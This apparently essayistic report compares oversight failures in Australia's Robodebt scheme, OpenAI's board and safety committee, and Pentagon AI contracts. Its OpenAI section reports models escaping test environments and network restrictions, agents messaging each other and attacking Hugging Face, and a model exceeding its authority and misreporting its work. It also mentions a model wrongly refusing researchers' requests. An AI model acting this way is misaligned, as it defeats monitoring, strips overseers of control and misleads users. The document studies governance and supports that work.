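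In November 2014, the lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The law required actual fortnightly income. Greggery (2023) writes in *Justice for Robodebt* that officials at Human Services knew of this advice by January 2015. He was the senior barrister assisting the royal commission that later investigated the scheme. The commission was a public inquiry that could compel evidence.

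On 20 February 2015 the Social Services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a paper stating that the plan would need a change in the law. Six days later, Human Services drafted a budget proposal stating that no change would be needed. According to Greggery, nobody at either department clearly explained the reversal. He points out that the government needed votes from other parties to pass laws in the Senate, where many of its bills were already waiting. A cabinet committee approved the proposal in March. The royal commission found that the document mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle, so the committee, like the people who made the final decision to launch Challenger, did not have the objection in front of it.

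### Obeying the tribunal and carrying on

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was cheaper and simpler than a court. The tribunal takes the official's place and decides the case afresh, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) explains. Its decision is legally binding, but only for that case. Tribunal members began to question the legal basis for averaging in 2016, according to Shorten, a later minister, in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Murphy counts about 29 decisions against the practice by the end of May 2017.

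The department could comply with each ruling and change nothing else. It cancelled or recalculated that person's debt and did not appeal. The person who had won had no reason to appeal either, so the legal question went no higher. First-tier rulings on welfare were also not published, so the next person to receive a letter could not find them. An appeal would have brought the cases into the open. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the royal commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

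Accepting these losses also cost the government little. It claimed about $1.763 billion from 433,000 people, or roughly $4,100 each, so if the 29 debts were of average size, giving up all of them cost about $120,000. Losing an appeal would have put the entire $1.763 billion in doubt. The department therefore had a strong incentive not to appeal, although this does not prove that officials reasoned this way.

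Department officials had some excuse for not treating each ruling as final. The tribunal made about 13,000 decisions a year, and the head of the department's appeals branch testified that her 400 staff could not read them all, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She had not read an important 2017 decision on averaging. Tribunal members can also disagree with one another, and an agency could not practically rebuild a national programme after every defeat. But a department that thinks the tribunal has the law wrong can ask a court to decide. Terry Carney, a long-serving member who ruled against Robodebt, said the department usually appealed quickly when a decision threatened a major policy. It never did so over Robodebt, The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports. Carney applied for another term in the same year as his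 rulings and said he was surprised not to get one, but the timing alone does not show that the rulings were the reason.

The same thing could happen with a machine-learning system that screened benefit claims. A tribunal could correct one claimant's result while the model went on producing similar errors for everyone else. The similarity might also be harder to recognise, because a learned model may have no single rule that a tribunal member could read and reject, as they could with averaging.

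### The department's defence, and what the Ombudsman heard

Human Services told a Senate inquiry in 2017 that the scheme had changed neither its data-matching method nor the way it calculated differences in income. The royal commission found this claim untrue. The paper Morrison signed had described the process then in use as a manual one that used actual fortnightly income. Colleen Taylor, an employee, had written to the department's secretary that the claim was misleading. According to Greggery, the secretary practically ignored Taylor.

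The department also relied on the letters, which gave people a chance to explain. Some of its legal advice assumed that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report income, which the commission called "an extraordinary assumption" in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, an advocacy group. The matching did find some genuine debts. Murphy describes about 202,000 people in the later class action whose debts officials had mostly worked out from payslips, bank statements and similar records, and he thought most of their claims would probably fail. But officials could have used the same tax data to choose which cases to check, without treating an average as proof.

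By January 2017 the press was reporting many complaints. The department paused the system to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. That month, a lawyer inside Human Services concluded that averaging was unlawful. The department had begun to seek outside legal advice, but the commission concluded that the secretary stopped this when she returned from leave.

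The Ombudsman learned of the 2014 advice only in a misleading form. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the royal commission's findings on how this happened. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, did not mention the advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January. The lawyer who had approved the advice then wrote a second opinion that contradicted it. The royal commission found that the second opinion was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it. Social Services sent the Ombudsman both documents and said the first concerned an earlier plan that officials had since revised. Officials had not revised the plan, and the department withheld the instructions to the lawyers that would have shown this.

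The Ombudsman's April report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), criticised the system's planning, testing and usability but said it was "capable of accurately calculating the debt" (quoted in Computerworld's *Ombudsman*, 2017). That was true of people who had steady earnings or supplied every payslip. The department accepted all eight recommendations and resumed the scheme. The inquiry could have exposed the scheme's legal problem, but it made the scheme easier to defend, and ministers cited the report in its defence. In a follow-up two years later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) welcomed "significant progress" on the recommendations while the department was still averaging incomes.

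### Two women go to court

In early 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a university student represented by Victoria Legal Aid, asked the Federal Court to declare her debt unlawful. After her lawyers filed their evidence, the department found that it had counted some income twice. It cut the debt to about $700 and then to nothing, and the two sides argued over whether a ruling would still serve any purpose.

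Within weeks, Victoria Legal Aid filed a second case for Deanna Amato. It says the department had sent its letters to her old address, added a penalty and seized her tax refund to recover a debt of $2,754. Greggery writes that the department could not reduce this debt to zero on the facts of the case. The government asked the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, for an opinion, and in September he advised that the scheme was unlawful.

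On 27 November 2019 the government agreed to a court order declaring Amato's debt invalid, but the order applied only to her. The practice ended because the government decided to stop claiming debts based on averages alone. It expected to lose Amato's case and faced a class action filed eight days before the order. If the department had found a way to cancel Amato's debt too, her case might have stalled like Masterton's. A declaration covering the other people affected came only in June 2021, when Murphy approved the class action settlement, too late to prevent any new debts.

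### What it cost

The government had recovered about $751 million from 381,000 people. In May 2020 it promised to refund them, and it cancelled the debts others had not yet paid. Under the settlement it paid another $112 million, including legal costs, mainly to compensate people for the time they had gone without their money. Repayment could not undo all the harm, and two mothers told the royal commission about sons who had killed themselves after being pursued by the department for debts.

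Compensation payments were still going on in 2026. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government planned a law to exempt compensation for about 125,000 people from tax and from the income tests for benefits. Without an exemption, the compensation could count as income and reduce a person's benefit.

### Ignorance, concealment and the reforms

In 2021, Murphy saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and he thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The royal commission had far more evidence, with over 900,000 documents and more than 100 witnesses, and in 2023 it reported "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the legal flaw hidden. It also found that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions or bringing important ones to senior officials. Lawyers left unwelcome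 advice in draft so that it never became the department's official position.

Both accounts can be right about different people. A better system for passing on rulings might have helped the head of the appeals branch, who had read neither the 2017 ruling nor the 2014 advice. It would have done little about officials who knew of the problem and kept it from others.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments bring significant tribunal rulings to their leaders, that the tribunal publish those rulings, and that budget proposals include any legal advice on whether the proposal needed a new law. It also recommended a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman, and stronger powers for the Ombudsman to obtain information. It asked the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. That body would have no stated power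 to halt them, whereas some AI laws require whoever deploys a system to suspend it in certain circumstances. The government accepted nearly all the recommendations, at least in principle.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and reported in March 2026. It found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the departments were preparing the 2015 proposal. It called both acts serious corrupt conduct. The Commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and the former secretary of Human Services, of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions by witnesses could not be used in a criminal trial. It also noted that the government had carried out the reforms to budget proposals and Ombudsman inquiries.

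A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024, with added powers to refer and escalate important cases. That month Social Services announced how it would review debts affected by income apportionment, another way of assigning earnings to fortnights. The department said it would follow its own reading of the law rather than an August tribunal decision that had cast doubt on its method. This time it stated its position publicly, so people with such debts at least knew there was a position they could challenge.

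In October 2026 the Ombudsman criticised an algorithm that sets the level of government-funded home care for older people. Assessors enter the information but cannot change the result, even when they think it is clinically wrong, according to UA.News' *Омбудсман Австралії назвав алгоритм оцінки догляду за літніми несправедливим*, which relays a report in The Guardian. The government had announced in July that assessors could refer mistakes to the health department. The Ombudsman doubted this was enough and called for a law letting assessors correct the results themselves. He also found that the responsible agency had not carried out the Robodebt commission's recommendations on transparency.

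## OpenAI: a board's dismissal order and a committee's power over releases

The board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had legal authority over its whole organisation, whereas the Australian tribunal could make binding orders about only one debt at a time. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were due to leave the board.

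### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI started as a charity in 2015 and in 2019 created a company that could take money from investors. The charity's board controlled the company, and a majority of directors could dismiss the chief executive. Investors and employees could not vote on who sat on the board.

Altman was one of six directors. The others were Greg Brockman, the board's chair and OpenAI's president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

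- Friday 17 November: Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, heard just before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that evening.
- Saturday 18 November: Investors and executives pressed the board to bring Altman back.
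- Sunday 19 November: Talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video service Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.
- Monday 20 November: Employees published a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised all of them jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.
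- Tuesday 21 November: Late in the evening OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, the new chair, and the economist Larry Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left it.

The board could dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his successor. OpenAI's models ran on Microsoft's computers, and according to press reports at the time, OpenAI had yet to receive much of the roughly $13 billion Microsoft had committed. Employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt an upcoming sale of some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

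Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat believable. Nixon had needed to replace one official who refused, but the board would have needed to replace hundreds of specialists at once. The board's opponents also had an alternative to OpenAI. Nadella said that week that Microsoft had the people, computing power and legal rights to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

According to the staff letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Destroying OpenAI would not have stopped its work, since many of the same people could have continued it at Microsoft. This weakened what would normally be a strong threat from a board. It is unclear how many employees would have moved, as signing a letter is easier than changing jobs.

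### What the directors objected to

Toner gave her reasons on a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had misled other directors to try to get her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper that he thought made OpenAI look bad compared with its competitor Anthropic. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written the outside directors a long memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying, and that much of its material came from Murati.

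Altman acknowledged in March 2024 that he should have handled the dispute over the paper more gracefully. He later called the whole episode a failure of governance by well-meaning people, including himself.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to answer. It concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed Toner's complaints about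 safety processes.

The directors did not order anyone to withdraw a model, and ChatGPT kept running throughout. The employees might have accepted an order to delay one product, because it would not have threatened their chief executive or their share sale, but the directors would still have needed them to carry it out.

### The joint board and the test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that reviewed powerful new models before release. Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, reports that he told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the records and found approval for only one.

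Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the joint board's approval. According to Hagey, OpenAI's directors learned of the test when an employee mentioned it to one of them after a board meeting. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in 2024. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. The company later confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of GPT-4 and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand.

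Microsoft had both the model and the search engine, so it could start the test without OpenAI's help. It had agreed to get the joint board's approval first. That requirement was closer to the "joint decision" over British air bases than to the British key for a Thor missile.

### Resignations in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had become a lower priority than "shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received close to the promised share.

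His complaint shows the dependence running the other way, because the company controlled something the safety team needed.

OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever started his own company. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched the day before Sutskever announced his departure, stayed on sale.

The departures did draw attention to how OpenAI treated people who left. Journalists found that former employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the requirement within days and released former employees from it. That made it easier for people who left later to explain why. As in October 1973, a resignation could have an effect beyond the loss of one worker only if the person explained it.

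### Resignations and dismissals in 2026

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure in July, days before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's promises to the state attorneys general. Neither departure had a traceable effect on a deployment.

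Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September. He warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). That week Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, connects Altman's caution to resignations and warnings from former researchers and to disclosures about agents breaking out of test environments. OpenAI had already paused some training in August because of such an incident, so Coxon's departure was at most one of several influences on Altman.

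David Robinson left OpenAI in late September. He had run the team responsible for safety transparency, whose work included the documents OpenAI publishes about its models, according to Sputnik's *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026). Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* reports that in The Atlantic he attributed his departure to the company's culture and what he considered its unsafe approach to development. He argued that no one should build more capable models until new science can ensure that they make safe decisions.

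OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In an open letter to the board and its safety committee, they then asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety. OpenAI replied that they had broken rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It agreed with them about monitoring and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. The letter probably did not prompt those contracts, since Altman had endorsed outside evaluation before the dismissals.

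OpenAI also reorganised some of its internal overseers, splitting up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moving work on biological and cyber threats into the teams that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* offers a defence of the change, which is that a central team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them, and that assessors learn more when they work beside engineers. The Columbia investigators had recommended that NASA do the opposite.

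### A committee that can hold back a release

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, two weeks after Sutskever and Leike announced their departures. The committee's role was to make recommendations, and Altman helped lead it, according to Roth's *OpenAI has a new safety team*. Altman stepped down from the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI then announced that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

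The committee's powers became part of an agreement with two states in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, and OpenAI needed to satisfy both. The memorandum signed by the California Attorney General (2025) contains these terms:

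- The committee belongs to the nonprofit. A contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safety measures, including a halt to a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits.
- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings and receives its information.
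- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.

Delaware issued a statement of no objection, which has matching terms according to Not For Private Gain. The state's attorney general must also receive advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

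The rule about shareholders requires directors to ignore the kind of gain that tempted the switch holder in the earlier illustration. They may not be able to. Not For Private Gain reports that most of them have business ties to OpenAI or interests in the industry, and two directors appointed in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

The California agreement does not specify who appoints the committee's members. The nonprofit's board would ordinarily choose them, because the committee is part of that board. But almost all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, and so did the three committee members who served with Kolter in 2025, SecurityWeek reports. The agreement required a second director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board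 and the committee in September and may be that director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

The committee does not operate OpenAI's servers. To halt a release, it would have to tell the company's managers, who would tell staff not to release the model. This is easier than running a company against its employees' wishes, because staff only have to hold the model back, and a few weeks' delay is less likely to provoke a revolt than the loss of a chief executive. Withdrawing a model that customers already use would require staff to shut it down. The memorandum explicitly covers halting a release but does not mention withdrawal.

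If the company released a model anyway, the nonprofit could presumably sue under the contract or replace the company's directors, although most of those directors would be voting on their own removal. California could take a dispute over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco. Each of these steps would probably take longer than a launch. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

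Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. The testimony, quoted by the campaign Not For Private Gain, does not identify the models or the reasons. The campaign also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, has its own staff for this work. The committee may therefore have to judge OpenAI's models largely on OpenAI's own evidence.

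### The pauses of 2026

A veto over releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It was undergoing a cybersecurity test at the time. OpenAI controlled the machines, but the warning signs did not reach the people who needed them. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May one of its teams noticed forbidden internet access and agents leaving messages for one another. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these findings were, and testing resumed. Nobody has disclosed whether the committee knew about them.

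OpenAI stopped or delayed several kinds of work that year:

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | It restored access after adding tests and monitoring |
| After the Hugging Face attack | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Runs resumed one by one under new controls |
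| Two weeks in the summer | Reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models meant for release | It resumed smaller training runs under stricter controls |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The run restarted |
| From late September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October |
| 28 September | The planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI held the model back |

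OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the first pause followed failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. Altman announced the August slowdown himself. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quotes him as saying that the company had always intended to act if its models' abilities got ahead of its safety work.

OpenAI also gave employees clearer authority to stop dangerous activity. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that now pages safety, security and research staff about the most serious alerts. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. Unlike the committee, these employees have access to the controls, but they work for the company, and its managers can change the rule.

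On 20 September a model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours more to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. That is well beyond 30 minutes, though Mint does not report whether the alert was among the most serious. During the wider pause that followed, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of their test environments and repaired the flaws they found before training resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

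In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not the model that escaped, sometimes went ahead without asking permission or misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for describing its work to users. It was also less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits. OpenAI gave up its planned October launch, but the earlier GPT-6 Astra remained available, so customers lost no existing service.

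The public record does not show whether the committee took part in the decision not to release the model. Сизов (2026) writes in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee has the final say over releases, but CBS News and Mint mention only the company and its safety staff. If managers made the decision on their own, the committee had nothing to veto, though they may have acted because they expected the committee to refuse.

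There is almost as little public evidence about the committee's role in the training pauses. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that the committee was overseeing its review of the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI's August accounts of the slowdown do not mention the committee, and neither does its *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced that the largest run had restarted. There is no public evidence that the committee ordered a pause or approved a restart.

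## The Pentagon and its AI suppliers, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI could pause its own training runs because it controlled the machines they ran on. A company that sells AI to the American military usually can't pause its software, because the Pentagon or one of its contractors runs it. In 2018 Google left a Pentagon project under pressure from its employees, and the project continued with other suppliers. In 2026 Anthropic wanted to keep selling to the Pentagon but refused to allow two uses of its model Claude. The government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, signed a deal with OpenAI within hours, and tried to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

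### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Its analysts had far more footage than they could watch, and the software was meant to pick out vehicles, buildings and people. Google supplied image-recognition tools as a subcontractor. Most Google employees learned of the work only in early 2018.

In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the company's work for the Pentagon and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned. Google's managers had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signers replied that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to help with those tasks.

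On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A week later Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms, but allowed other military work.

The employees got what they wanted from Google, which needed their skills more than it needed a contract reportedly worth about $9 million. Google didn't run Maven, however, and its departure may have delayed the project but didn't end it. Google let the contract run out, which gave the Pentagon months to find replacements. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of the work, and Amazon and Microsoft supplied parts of it. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later it raised the limit to about $1.3 billion.

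Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Two of its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to make that happen. That July, Google won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. In December, its Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform for its staff. In April 2026, hundreds of Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. According to press reports that month, Google nevertheless agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The agreement reportedly discouraged domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations.

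### The two uses Anthropic refused

Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the Anthropic dispute as a return of the tensions over Maven. This time the objection came from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out this history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. Anthropic got a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans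 and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks a target without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon, which by then called itself the Department of War, discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He negotiated by email for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract.

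The argument grew more bitter that month after an American raid captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive asked a software contractor about Claude's part in the operation. Pentagon officials took the question as a sign that they might not be able to count on Claude in combat, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Lin found nothing in the record showing what concerned the executive, or that Anthropic had tried to stop Claude's use in the raid. Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to it.

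Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's abilities "exquisite" but said other suppliers would never have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that might sabotage military systems, or compel it to provide Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies.

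Amodei refused publicly on Thursday. On Friday afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then banned military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, including those unrelated to the military. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

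### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that Friday night. In its published account, the company listed three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions of the kind a social-credit system makes. It said it would keep control of several safeguards. It would provide its models only through the cloud, not install them on weapons or other devices, and it would run its own safety software and decide how it worked. OpenAI staff with security clearances would also stay involved.

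The contract language OpenAI quoted was weaker than its list. The Pentagon could use the models for all lawful purposes, and was barred from letting them direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or its own policy required human control. After criticism, including from OpenAI's employees, Sam Altman acknowledged that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy. OpenAI and the Pentagon then added a term against intentional surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement in March, but it remained in force.

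If OpenAI's safety layer works as OpenAI described, OpenAI has more technical control than Anthropic did, although Amodei told his staff that the layer was "safety theater". A company that runs the filter between a user and a model can block requests during an operation, which is the power Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI not to use this power, or the power may be narrower in practice than OpenAI suggested. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI published only parts of the contract.

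Altman did not present it as a way to influence military decisions. At a staff meeting the following week, he told employees that they might approve of the strike on Iran and object to the invasion of Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to a partial transcript obtained by CNBC and quoted by Techdirt.

The Pentagon found a supplier that would sign about as quickly as Nixon had found an official who would, which took him one evening, but replacing the software took longer. Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. Anthropic could have caused far more trouble by ending its support at once, but it never tried to.

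### What a supplier controls on a closed network

Anthropic told the appeals court in April that it cannot manipulate Claude once the Pentagon has put it on a classified network, AP (2026) reported. Lin found that the government had no evidence to the contrary. Anthropic hands over a finished model, and the Pentagon or a contractor runs it. The company cannot see what users type, change the model or shut it down. It also cannot patch Claude the way a software company patches a program, so it has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations.

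| Way of limiting use | What is left of it on a closed network |
|---|---|
| Remote shutdown or alteration | Nothing |
| Filters that block requests as they arrive | Nothing in Claude Gov, which only records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see |
| Contract terms | Still binding, but Anthropic cannot detect or prevent a breach |
| Refusals trained into the model | Still work, and stay the same until someone replaces the model |
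| Withholding new versions | Still possible, with no effect on the version in use |

In his memo recommending the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could do this after deployment. Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in military operations. He later explained that this claim came from a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two bans.

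If Anthropic had refused an exception, it could not have stopped the Pentagon from going ahead. But Pentagon lawyers might have told a commander to obey the contract, and he might have waited for an answer while an attack was under way. A contract term can work as a veto if the other side keeps its word, which is also how the "joint decision" over British air bases is meant to work. The Pentagon was therefore right that such a term could delay an operation, although it was wrong that Anthropic had an off-switch.

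Trained refusals work even if the Pentagon ignores the contract. During training, Anthropic rewards Claude for declining certain requests, and the resulting tendency is part of the weights that the Pentagon runs. But Anthropic has to choose these refusals before delivery, so it cannot tailor them to a particular raid. Claude may also refuse a request that Anthropic would have allowed.

Both courts considered a case of this kind from 2025, when Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the researchers had used the ordinary commercial model, which refuses more than Claude Gov, and that Anthropic had worked with its partners to fix the problem. The case was weak evidence about the model the military used. But the government's worry was reasonable in general, because testing can miss rare failures. If a model wrongly refuses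 one urgent request in a thousand, a test with 500 such requests has about a 61% chance of finding no refusals.

This problem applies to other AI suppliers too. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument concerned trust, because a company with strong views might secretly train them into a future model. Testing might not catch that either, but a company that had signed the "all lawful uses" term could do the same.

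### Claude in use after the order

Press reports said the military used Claude in the attack on Iran that began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. Some said Claude worked inside the Maven Smart System, the successor to the project Google had left. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the war after the talks had collapsed. Anthropic could not have confirmed any particular use.

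These reports are plausible, and they do not mean that anyone disobeyed the order, because Trump and Hegseth had both allowed a transition of up to six months. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic's lawyers pointed out in court that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by requiring the company to keep providing Claude while forbidding contractors to use Anthropic as a supplier.

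Civilian agencies that depended less on Claude moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the day of Trump's order, and the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform. The Treasury removed Claude from its systems within a week. These agencies and the military had received the same order and controlled their own access, but the military was about to use Claude in a war.

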